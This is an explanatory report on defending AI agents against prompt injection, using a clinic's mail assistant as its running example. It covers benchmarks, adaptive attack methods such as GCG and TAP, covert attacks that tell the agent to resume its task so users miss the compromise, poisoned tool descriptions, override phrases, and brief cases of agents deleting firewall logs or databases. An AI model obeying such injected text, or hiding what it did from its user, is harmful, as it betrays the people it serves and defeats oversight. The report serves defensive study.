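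A detector trained on two sets of attacks flagged 65.2 percent of harmless messages that contain words such as "ignore" or "cancel". After the researchers added similar harmless messages to the training data, it flagged 0.6 percent, and its F1 on one of the attack sets fell from 0.770 to 0.730. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for false-alarm rates on the buyer's own mail.

When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the clinic's assistant reads 200 outside messages a day, or 73,000 a year, and 1 in 1,000 is hostile. A detector that catches 90 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages would raise about 66 real alarms and 729 false ones a year. A receptionist who checked them all would find about one attack in every twelve alarms, and the detector would still miss about seven attacks a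 year.

Hashmi and colleagues found it easier to judge what the assistant was about to do than what a message was meant to achieve. Once the assistant had called a tool, a classifier could predict whether the destination was the one the attacker wanted, with an F1 of 0.939 even on the later phase. A check at that point is part of the software around the model, and it still works when a message has fooled the model.

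### AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Researchers have compared many of these defences on two fixed tests from 2024. One of them, AgentDojo, simulates workplaces with email, bank accounts, travel bookings and a Slack-style message system. It pairs an ordinary task, such as summarising unread mail, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that the attack text goes where a stranger's text would naturally appear, for instance in the body of an email. When the agent has finished, ordinary code, rather than another model, checks whether the message was sent or the money moved.

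The original AgentDojo had 97 tasks and 629 security cases. Lee and colleagues ran a later version with 949 task-attack pairs. Two AgentDojo scores may come from different sets of cases, so anyone comparing them should check the version number.

InjecAgent is larger but simpler. According to Wu and Lim, it has 1,054 cases built from 17 tools that a user might call and 62 that an attacker might want called. Some attacks try to cause direct harm and others try to steal data. Hashmi and colleagues report that InjecAgent tested 30 agents, and that attacks succeeded 24 percent of the time against one that used GPT-4. The rate rose to 47 percent when the attacks began with a phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions.

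A fixed test uses the same attack wording on every model, so a low success rate may only mean that the wording doesn't work on that model. Wu and Lim gave 510 InjecAgent cases to Jev, a model that can't write text and only picks an action from a list. The original attacks made it pick the attacker's action in 1.8 percent of cases. No attack succeeded with the extra phrase that had nearly doubled the success rate against GPT-4. The researchers then had a program rewrite each attack up to 24 times, keeping the changes that raised the probability Jev gave to the attacker's action, and the success rate rose to 3.5 percent. That is still low, and the test covered a single decision, but a buyer who saw only the result with the extra phrase would have concluded that Jev could not be attacked.

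Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. Anthropic replaced one for the same reason, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news service.

### Attacks designed against the defence

An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against a specific defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argued for testing defences with adaptive attacks. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including every kind described above: marking untrusted text, training a model to separate instructions from data (as in StruQ), and screening with classifiers. Other defences planted a secret or a check that an injection would disturb.

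The attackers knew which defence they faced and could keep trying. They used four methods: following the model's internal gradients, which show how a small change in the text would alter the output; training another model to write attacks through reinforcement learning; having a model propose variations on an attack and keeping the best; and asking people to break the defences. The creators of most of the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

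The original tests had mostly used attacks written before the defence existed, so they showed mainly that the defence stopped those attacks. The 90 percent figure is a good reason to disregard a near-zero attack success rate from any test in which nobody tried to beat the defence. It doesn't estimate how often an attack on today's assistants would work, because an attacker with unlimited tries and detailed feedback is stronger than most people who write to a clinic, and many of the defended models were smaller or older than current products.

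### Automating the search for an attack

The threat to an ordinary business depends partly on how much skill and effort an adaptive attack requires. Hofer and colleagues tested two automated methods, both first developed for jailbreaks, on 80 pairs of tasks in AgentDojo.

GCG requires access to the model's weights, so it works only on models that anyone can download. It surrounds the attacker's request with tokens that look like gibberish, then swaps them one at a time for others that make the answer the attacker wants more likely. With TAP, the attacker only has to send the model text and see what it does. TAP extends PAIR, the method behind the attacks on robots, by trying several versions of an attack at each step, dropping the weak ones and developing the rest.

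TAP did better than GCG, succeeding in 45.2 percent of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, compared with 24.1 percent for GCG. TAP's attacks read like ordinary, commanding prose, so a filter that looks for gibberish would miss them. The method also worked when the attacker didn't know what the user would ask for. An attack tuned on several typical tasks did at least as well as one tuned to a single task, so an attacker could use it knowing only that a company has a mail assistant.

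GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, resisted the attacks much better. TAP succeeded in about 5 percent of attempts, and on 30 percent of tasks when it had four independent attempts. (Four attempts that each succeed 5 percent of the time can break at most 20 percent of tasks, so the two figures probably measure different things.) Attacks tuned on the small open models didn't work on GPT-5, so an attacker needs access to the model he wants to attack, or to one very like it. For a popular product, that access is easy to get. He can buy a subscription and practise on his own account, then send the victim only the version that worked.

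### Successes that the user doesn't notice

An attack success rate counts every success alike, but some are easier to catch. An assistant that changes a password on a stranger's orders may tell its user so in its final answer, in which case he can change it back. Lee and colleagues call this an overt success. In a covert success, the final answer deals only with the user's own request. Every success is one or the other, so

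$$\text{attack success rate} = \text{covert rate} + \text{overt rate}.$$

In a study of 2,087 successful attacks, whether a success was overt or covert depended largely on what the agent did after carrying out the attacker's request. An agent's final answer tends to describe its most recent action. In 71 percent of overt successes, the agent stopped after carrying out the request, so its answer reported it. In 68 percent of covert successes, the agent went back to the user's task first, so its answer was about that task.

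An attacker can encourage the second pattern by instructing the agent, in the injected text, to return to its original task. On the four models the researchers tested, this raised the covert rate by 3.8 to 12 percentage points over the best earlier attack. Their attack also had the highest covert rate under each of five defences, which included a classifier, delimiters around the data and a check on every tool call. The models were not the newest. Another language model judged which answers revealed the attack, though the researchers compared some of its judgements with people's.

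An owner can't rely on an assistant's replies to detect injection. A reply may leave out the password change, but the record of tool calls will show it. When a vendor says that users would notice a compromise, the buyer should ask whether the vendor has measured how often they do.

### What developers report for current models

Many of the latest figures come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. It runs public competitions in which people try to inject instructions into agents, then compiles the successful attacks into a benchmark. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these competitions, and their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI models. Gray Swan is therefore not wholly independent of the companies whose models it grades, but a company would find it harder to skew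 such a test in its favour than one it wrote itself.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's published results for Opus 5. The attacker succeeded on 0.2 percent of single attempts and within 15 attempts in 2.0 percent of cases. Against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, the attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in 16.5 percent of cases. TechFeed describes the test as 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, which the agent operates by viewing the screen and clicking. OpenAI published a result for GPT-6 Astra on a Gray Swan test of the same three kinds of work, with 1,810 attacks. It also ran its own test with GPT-Red, in which the share of attacks that Astra resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent.

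The table adds two tests of Opus 5 in Anthropic's own products. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the test of browser agents. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports the other, in which a hired company attacked the coding agent Claude Code.

| Model | Setting | Who ran or built the test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
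| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, tools and graphical interfaces; 1,130 attacks | Gray Swan benchmark; Anthropic published the result | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | The same | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tools and graphical interfaces; 1,810 attacks | Gray Swan, with OpenAI | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Injections written by GPT-Red | OpenAI | Average per attack | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Anthropic published the result | Not comparable with the rows above | 0% |
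| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code in auto mode, 72 scenarios | Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic | 10 runs of each scenario | 0.00% |

Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test that Anthropic reports, so the Opus 5 rows are also a fair guide to the newer model, except for pasted text.

Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model that Anthropic released in October, largely matched the company's best models at resisting adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it was less resistant than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan test, mainly in graphical interfaces. Yet Haiku 5.5 refused more of users' own harmful requests in computer-use tests, so a model's refusal of such requests is again weak evidence that it resists injection.

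OpenAI also tested what an agent does when it comes across instructions that nobody wrote with its task in mind. It placed agents in a simulated browser where they could find a message board full of requests to reveal private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, followed such instructions in 52 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52 percent figure isn't an estimate of how often it happens in normal use.

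### Why the figures can't be ranked

Astra's rate in the table is four times Opus 5's, but the two are not directly comparable because OpenAI and Anthropic used different selections of Gray Swan's attacks. OpenAI's selection may have been harder. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the one model in both companies' results, succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0 percent of cases according to Anthropic and 27.0 percent according to OpenAI. Scaling Astra's rate down in the same proportion gives about 6.3 percent. That is still higher than Opus 5's rate, but the proportion may not be the same for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

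The safeguards used in testing also differ. OpenAI submitted a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic ran most of its tests of Haiku 5.5 without the extra protection that customers get. A buyer who uses a model through a programming interface may not get all the safeguards in the vendor's own app, and should ask for the figure measured with the safeguards they will have.

The setting can matter more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reported that no attack on an older model, Opus 4.6, succeeded in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts. In a graphical interface, 17.8 percent of first attempts on the same model succeeded. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. For its successor, Opus 4.8, VentureBeat later reported that 7.03 percent of single attempts succeeded in coding, or 2.09 percent with safeguards,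 and about 31 percent succeeded in the browser before safeguards. The rise in coding from zero to 7.03 percent may reflect a weaker model or a stronger attacker, and the two numbers alone aren't enough to determine which, but either way the coding figure is irrelevant to someone connecting a browser agent.

Claude Code's auto mode combines a trained model with a check on incoming content and another on the agent's intended actions. Trajectory Labs attacked it ten times in each of 72 scenarios, and every attack failed. At best, if the 720 runs were independent, this shows with about 95 percent confidence that such attacks succeed less than about 0.4 percent of the time.

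That bound covers only attacks like the 72 in the test. Johann Rehberger, who writes as wunderwuzzi, then designed an attack specifically for auto mode. When a user asked for a summary of a website, the attack ran Rehberger's code on the user's machine in 60 to 80 percent of attempts. His sample was small, and he was looking for one route that worked whereas Trajectory Labs tried many, so the results don't contradict each other. An ordinary user is likely to meet attacks like the ones that failed in the test, but a company with a determined enemy should plan for attacks like Rehberger's.

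### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

This formula gives the earlier figure of about a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, when each has a 1 percent chance. Sending 100 emails costs an attacker almost nothing.

Published results let a reader check whether real attempts behave like this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for an older model at three numbers of attempts:

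| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula is close at 10 attempts and far too pessimistic at 100. The probable reason is that the average hides large differences between scenarios. If 5 scenarios in 100 always gave way and the other 95 never did, the success rate would be 5 percent after one attempt and still 5 percent after a thousand. More generally, let $p_i$ be the success rate in scenario $i$. The chance of a success within $n$ attempts, averaged over $N$ scenarios, is

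$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^n\big],$$

and this can never exceed what the formula gives for the average $p$.

The lower figure may understate an owner's risk, because the owner's set-up may be one in which attacks succeed every time, and an average over other people's scenarios can't show whether it is. An attacker who learns from each failure may also succeed more often than one whose attempts are independent. A vendor's figure for 10 or 15 attempts is therefore more useful than its figure for one, and a buyer shouldn't calculate it from the single-attempt figure if the vendor has measured both.

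### A year of mail at the clinic

The clinic's risk depends on how many hostile messages arrive and how often they succeed. If the assistant receives 200 outside messages a day and 1 in 1,000 is hostile, it receives 73 hostile messages a year. Suppose 1 percent of them succeed. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic measured about this rate when testing an earlier model against an adaptive attacker, and called it a meaningful risk. The clinic should expect $73 \times 0.01 = 0.73$ compromises a year, and the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.99^{73}$, or about 52 percent.

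Nobody knows the true values for a small clinic, so it helps to see how the answer moves. The table gives the chance of at least one compromise in a year:

| Success rate per hostile message | 1 in 10,000 hostile (7.3 a year) | 1 in 1,000 (73 a year) | 1 in 100 (730 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 14% | 77% |
| 1% | 7% | 52% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 31% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Cutting the success rate from 1 percent to 0.2 percent lowers the middle figure from 52 to 14 percent, but a tenfold increase in hostile mail would push it back above 52 percent.

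The share of hostile messages is the least reliable number here. Google searched public web pages for injections, but no comparable count exists for private inboxes. The clinic could improve on the guess by having someone read a few thousand of its own old messages.

It is also doubtful that the attacks are independent, because hostile mail often comes in batches of the same text. Suppose all 73 messages were copies of one attack that either always works on this assistant or never does, with a 1 percent chance that it works. The expected number of compromises would still be 0.73 a year, but the clinic would have a 99 percent chance of none and a 1 percent chance of 73. Noticing the first few compromises would give the clinic some protection in the second case.

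The 1 percent rate could be too high or too low. Skilled people write most test attacks, while most of the injections Google found on the web were crude, so typical hostile mail should succeed less often. An attacker who wants this clinic's records in particular can practise on the same product first, as Rehberger did, and might then succeed more often than not with a single email. The rate will also change whenever the vendor replaces the model or an attacker publishes a new method.

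Finally, the calculation counts every compromise as one, although the harm depends on how much the clinic has let the assistant reach.

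## Designing the software so that injected instructions can do little

Training and filters lower the chance that the clinic's assistant will follow instructions in a hostile email, but they don't limit what it can do if it follows them. Several research groups have therefore assumed that the model will sometimes follow such instructions, and have designed the surrounding software to limit the consequences. In these designs, ordinary code controls which actions the agent may take, and the wording of an email can't override it.

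In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set the rule that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They think a general-purpose agent built on today's language models is unlikely to meet this rule reliably, so each design they describe prevents the agent from doing some tasks.

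### Fixed lists of actions

In the strictest design, the model reads a request and can only choose from actions that programmers wrote in advance. Ordinary software carries out the chosen action and returns nothing to the model. A shop's chatbot, for example, might only be able to link to a customer's last order or direct the customer to the password settings.

The clinic's menu might contain three actions: send the opening hours, send a patient's appointment time to the address in her record, or pass the message to a receptionist. A hostile email could make the model pick the wrong action but could not add a fourth. The clinic would still have to check that each action does no harm when the model picks it wrongly. Patients with unusual questions would also have to wait for a receptionist.

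### Planning before reading

An agent can do more if it writes its own list of actions for each request. In a plan-then-execute design, the model sees only the user's request when it decides which tools to call and in what order. The software then makes the model follow that plan, whatever the tools return.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss. The plan has two steps, reading the calendar and sending a message to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't change the recipient or add a step that searches the inbox. It can still change the message's text, because the model writes the message after reading the calendar.

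*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes defining what such a plan guarantees by comparing the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. Roughly, the agent is secure if an attacker can achieve no more against it than against the reference agent. An agent can meet this standard and still do any harm that the plan itself allows. For example, if the plan sends a file to whatever address an email gives, and the email gives a false one, the reference agent would send the file there too.

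### Two models, one of them without tools

In Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the work is split between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary software, the controller, passes material between them under labels. To summarise the user's latest email, they work as follows:

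1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

An instruction in the email can make the summary false, but the instruction never reaches the privileged model, which has the tools. The controller may return an answer to the privileged model only if it can check that the answer is harmless, for example because the answer is one of a few fixed options. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this idea to a search for invoices. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, so an instruction hidden in a file can at most cause that file to be counted as an invoice.

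Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes the software more complicated, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. If a user asks the assistant to send a document to an address in meeting notes, the quarantined model has to extract the address. An instruction in the notes can make it return an attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will then have the document sent there without seeing the address.

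### CaMeL and a request at the clinic

The DeepMind team designed CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning) to fix this weakness and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from (its provenance) and who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its record, and the interpreter checks these records against a policy before each tool call.

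Suppose the clinic's receptionist asks the assistant to email Ana Hale the time of her next appointment, and adds that her new address is in the message she sent this morning. The privileged model might write this program:

```
message = latest_email_from("Ana Hale")
address = quarantined_model("Find the new email address", message)
time = next_appointment("Ana Hale")
send_email(recipient=address, body=time)
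```

After the first three lines, the interpreter holds these records:

| Value | How the program got it | Recorded origin | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| message | From the inbox | An outside sender | Clinic staff |
| address | The quarantined model extracted it from the message | An outside sender, inherited from the message | Clinic staff |
| time | From the scheduling system | The clinic's own records | Clinic staff, and the patient at the address in her record |

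The clinic's policy lets the assistant send appointment details to the address in the patient's record. For any other address, the assistant needs the receptionist's approval.

Suppose a stranger sent this morning's message in Mrs Hale's name, with an instruction that makes the quarantined model return his address. His address has the right format, so the second line succeeds. At the fourth line, the interpreter checks the recipient without using either model. The address came from an outside message and doesn't match the record, so the interpreter stops the program before the mail tool runs.

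The policy would also block a genuine message from Mrs Hale about her new address, because the interpreter tracks where an address came from but cannot check whether it is hers. The receptionist would have to phone her on the number already in her record to confirm it. If the receptionist approves the address without checking, the stranger still gets the appointment time.

### The cost in completed tasks

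In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace test, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. Among the kinds of injection CaMeL was built to stop, none succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

Li, Cao and Xiao (*ToolFence*, 2026) found a much larger loss when they ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with a different model. Wang, Ma and colleagues (*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, 2026) also found a much larger loss when they tested it on attacks that change a value in a tool call. *SPA* (2026) reports a similar loss for another system that plans first and then checks where values came from.

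| System and test | Tasks completed without the protection | Tasks completed with it | Attack success rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo, developers' result | 84% | 77% | None of the kinds it was built to stop |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo, Qwen3-max model | 66.3% | 43.1% | 0% |
| CaMeL with policies, changed values, Qwen3.6-27B model | 90.28% | 43.75% | 0.69% |
| SPA, AgentDojo, checks on values switched off and on | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0% |

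The models and tasks differ, so the losses in these rows aren't directly comparable. The middle two rows also come from researchers who were comparing CaMeL with their own systems. But the losses have a common cause, which is that security checks stop some runs before the task is finished. In the SPA test, about 53 percent of runs stopped at a check, typically because the agent tried to pass untrusted tool output to a more sensitive tool. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that a similar system called TypeGuard completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

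A buyer should therefore ask whether a vendor measured task completion with the policies switched on. The 77 percent figure alone would be a poor basis for planning staff time.

Better planning can reduce the human intervention that these defenses require. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, which also tracks the origin of values and keeps untrusted results in variables. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes Prudentia, which builds on FIDES and takes the security checks into account when choosing its steps. Prudentia completed slightly fewer AgentDojo tasks than FIDES (73.2 percent compared with 75.7 percent) but needed about half as much human intervention.

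### The right tool with the wrong value

In the clinic example, the stranger only had to change the recipient, without adding a step to the plan. Wang and colleagues call this parameter poisoning and tested it in 144 pairs of cases, each with one attacked case and one without an attack. Attacks on an undefended agent succeeded in 93.06 percent of cases. IPIGuard, which plans the sequence of tool calls in advance, still let 47.92 percent of attacks through. A list of permitted tools is therefore not enough when one of those tools can send money or data anywhere.

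Their own system, AuthorityFlow, decides which parts of a tool's output may determine which facts. For a bank transfer, it might accept the account number from a protected payee record but not from a transaction note. It makes this decision before it examines the value the agent wants to use. It then traces that value back to the facts behind it. For each fact $f$ with evidence $E$, it requires

$$V(f) = S(E,f) \wedge A(E,f),$$

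where $S$ means that the evidence supports the fact, $A$ means that its source is allowed to determine that fact, and $\wedge$ means "and". The attack success rate fell to 9.03 percent, while the agent still completed 82.64 percent of tasks when there was no attack. Without the check on sources, 62.5 percent of attacks succeeded. AuthorityFlow relies on a language model for these judgements, and a different model raised the attack success rate to 24.31 percent, so it offers a weaker guarantee than CaMeL in exchange for more completed tasks.

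ToolFence leaves more of the routine checking to ordinary code. Before the agent starts, an isolated model turns the user's request into a set of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, the allowed source of every sensitive input, and how many times the agent may use the tool. If the user asks to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, the permission covers one $100 payment to BillPay. The code blocks a second payment to BillPay or a payment to anyone else.

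The agent may need a step nobody foresaw, such as searching a drive for a file the user mentioned. A separate model reviews the step and can add a permission for it. In one test under attack, this review raised the share of tasks completed from 35.8 to 44.3 percent. But it also gives part of the decision back to a model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can spread instructions across several records so that a malicious step looks necessary, and the reviewer may then grant too much access.

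On AgentDojo, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2 percent to zero, while task completion fell only from 66.3 to 64.3 percent. It took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, while CaMeL took almost 13 times as long. On AgentLAB, which tests attacks that unfold over many steps, 29.4 percent of attacks still succeeded against ToolFence and 35.2 percent against CaMeL, so ToolFence's AgentDojo result doesn't show how well it would perform on long tasks.

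### Poisoned tool descriptions

A plan is safe from injected instructions only if the planner hasn't read any text written by outsiders. But the planner normally reads the descriptions of its tools, and outsiders write some of those.

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank customer who asks an agent to transfer money. A backup tool's description has been poisoned with an instruction to email the account details to an outside address first, and the agent adds that step to its plan. The researchers tried such attacks against five defences, including two that enforce rules on tool calls, and the attack success rate remained relatively high. They poisoned about 40 percent of the tools in each test, a higher share than a careful owner is likely to connect, so the results show a weakness but not how often an ordinary owner would encounter it.

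Their remedy, Tool-Guard, prevents one tool's description from influencing the choice of another. It checks whether each proposed call fits the user's request and whether its inputs appear in the request or in earlier results. If a call fails these checks, Tool-Guard moves that tool to a separate list. It then runs the planner twice to get the next step, each time with only one list's descriptions. The planner can still choose the email tool, but it no longer reads the backup tool's description when deciding whether to use the email tool.

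Shi and colleagues report that this reduced successful attacks to a negligible level and used about 1.5 times as many tokens. The lists start out undivided, so the defence depends on its check catching the first bad call. An owner can also prevent the problem, as ToolFence does, by giving the planner only tool information that someone has reviewed.

### When normal work looks like an attack

Some defences try to infer whether a stranger is controlling the agent by measuring how much outside text influenced a tool call. AttriGuard, for example, tests whether the agent would still make the call if that text had less influence.

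But legitimate work also depends on outside text. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice without giving her account number, the agent has to look it up, and the result must influence the payment. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) constructed two versions of 24 cases. The user authorised the same action with the same value in both versions, but the value came from the user in one and from a legitimate tool in the other. In all 24 cases, the action was scored as more like an attack when the value came from the tool. On average, this harmless change affected the score more than changing the action to one the user hadn't authorised.

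AttriGuard blocked 47.1 percent of authorised actions in these cases and 36.3 percent of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It did better in a separate test of complete tasks, where it cut the rate of the unauthorised outcome from 24.3 to 2.9 percent when outside text conflicted with the user's request. These defences can help, but an owner should test them on tasks that require looking things up. ToolFence avoids this confusion by specifying in advance that an account number may come from a named lookup tool.

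### Tasks these designs can't do safely

The stricter designs work best when the user knows what should happen. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts tasks by how much the request leaves to outside content. A user may specify the action and every detail, for example by asking the agent to save a new postal address given in the request. They may name the action but leave details to a file, as in "pay this bill". Or they may let outside content choose the action, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. The defences tested in the paper became less effective as requests left more to outside content.

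As *APEX* (2026) notes, a design that separates planning from reading can't express a task whose plan depends on what the agent reads. *The LLMbda Calculus* identifies such tasks among AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the agent must read an untrusted file and act on it. The policies block these tasks unless someone vouches for the file. *Learning to Inject* (2026) criticises plan-first designs for giving up the flexibility that makes agents useful. This objection is fair for a research assistant but weaker for a clinic that sends the same few kinds of message every day.

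A planner can cover some surprises by writing alternatives in advance. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen and clicking. Their planner never sees the screen, so it writes branches such as "if a cookie notice is visible, close it". The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The adapted system kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. That is a large loss, but it shows that planning can be separated from screen content even in these agents.

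### False content and mistaken trust

An attacker can also exploit a fixed plan without giving any instruction. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent followed its own plan by clicking on it, which took it to the attacker's site. CaMeL's usual policies can cover an action like "send this file to that address", but they don't help here because a click at a point on the screen has no fixed meaning.

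The same problem affects systems that check values carefully, because checking where a value came from can't show whether it is true. In one of ToolFence's remaining failures, the user's own request gave the attacker's bank account as that of a new landlord. The software allowed the payment because the account number came from the permitted source.

Most of these designs also treat everything the user enters as trusted, including text pasted from a stranger's email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest removing the user's message from the context window once the software has turned it into a command such as a database query. The message then can't directly influence the final answer, though it can still influence the query.

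### Policies and the code that enforces them

Someone has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date. Willison says he is nervous about users doing this. After two decades of work on application security, he still hasn't fully mastered Amazon's system for setting permissions. The clinic's rule about addresses is simple, but the clinic would need more rules for referrals, insurers and parents who write on behalf of children. A rule that is too strict blocks useful work, and staff who have to approve too many exceptions may stop reading them.

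The records of origin can also be wrong. Narisetty and colleagues warn that one deployed form of FIDES treats content as trusted if someone forgets to label it. The safer default is to treat unlabelled content as untrusted.

They compare the enforcing code with a reference monitor, a security mechanism first described in the 1970s. Such a monitor must check every action, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify. The path-checking flaw in Anthropic's file server shows how a small mistake can defeat a check even when no prompt injection could change the check's rules.

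Data can also leak through a program's choices. If a plan opens an outside web page only when a patient's test is positive, the owner of that page can learn the result from the visit, even though the request contains no patient data. Security researchers call this a side channel, and CaMeL's developers demonstrated several in their own system.

Few people have yet tested these systems with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence and which broke most of the 12 earlier defences. Narisetty and colleagues ran one such test on Progent, which checks tool calls against rules. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and their adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. The result is encouraging, but they used one small model and one attack template, so it doesn't show that a skilled attacker would fail.

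### What a sandbox adds

A policy can check a call to a mail tool because the recipient and contents are separate inputs. It is much harder to predict everything that a shell command or a newly written program will do. Such code can run in a sandbox, a restricted environment such as a virtual machine with access to only a few folders and network addresses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend sandboxing actions as good practice for every agent, whatever its design.

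A sandbox limits access even when the agent finds an unexpected route. Google's Antigravity, for example, could not have used the shell to print its protected file if the file had been outside the sandbox. An owner can also create a fresh sandbox for each task and delete it afterwards, which removes any malware that the agent installed there.

The sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. An attacker who takes it over, as in the Manus attack, can read whatever is stored there. An agent that finds a token like the one in the PocketOS case can still delete a live database over a permitted connection. A sandbox also doesn't stop an agent from misusing a tool it is allowed to call. The clinic's assistant could run in a sealed virtual machine and still use the mail tool to send an appointment time to a stranger.

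The agent's work also leaves the sandbox. A coding agent can write a backdoor, as Copilot did, without breaking any of the sandbox's restrictions. The owner therefore has to test the code before it leaves and have it reviewed by someone who didn't rely on the same agent.

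## Setting permissions, credentials and human approval

Even in a sealed virtual machine, the clinic's assistant needs access to the mail and scheduling systems, and someone has to decide what that access permits. The easiest order is to decide whose account the assistant uses, then what its credentials allow and for how long, then which actions it may take without human approval, and finally how much it may do before it must stop. Early choices can make later ones unnecessary. For example, if the assistant's account can't cancel appointments, the clinic doesn't need a rule about approving cancellations.

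### The agent's own account or the user's

The quickest way to start is to let the agent sign in as its user. Nobody has to create a separate account, and the agent can do whatever the user can. This also helps security, because if the agent has only its user's access, no prompt can make it open files that the user isn't allowed to see.

*Back to the Future*, a post by two staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues against letting an agent use its user's credentials. The agent gets far more access than its task needs, and the logs attribute its actions to the user. The organisation then can't prove who did what, which matters most for payments and health information. The NIST staff want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

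But a separate account is dangerous if it has more permissions than the people who can give the agent orders. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, gives an invented example of a company whose agent installs security updates on every machine. Someone inside the company but outside its privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own account allows this. This makes it a "confused deputy", a program that misuses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

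The software can prevent this by requiring several permissions at once. If $A$ is the set of actions open to the agent's account, $U$ the set open to the person asking, and $T$ the set that the task needs, the software should allow only the actions in all three:

$$A \cap U \cap T$$

When a patient emails the clinic, $U$ contains her own appointment time and nothing about anyone else. $T$ is the hardest set to write down, because someone has to foresee what each task will need.

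### What each credential allows, and for how long

Developers often give an agent an API key, a fixed string of characters that works until somebody cancels it. Anyone who copies the key can use it, and the NIST staff note that people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The keys also tend to give access to everything a service offers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise limiting each credential to specific resources, operations and times, and replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when the job ends.

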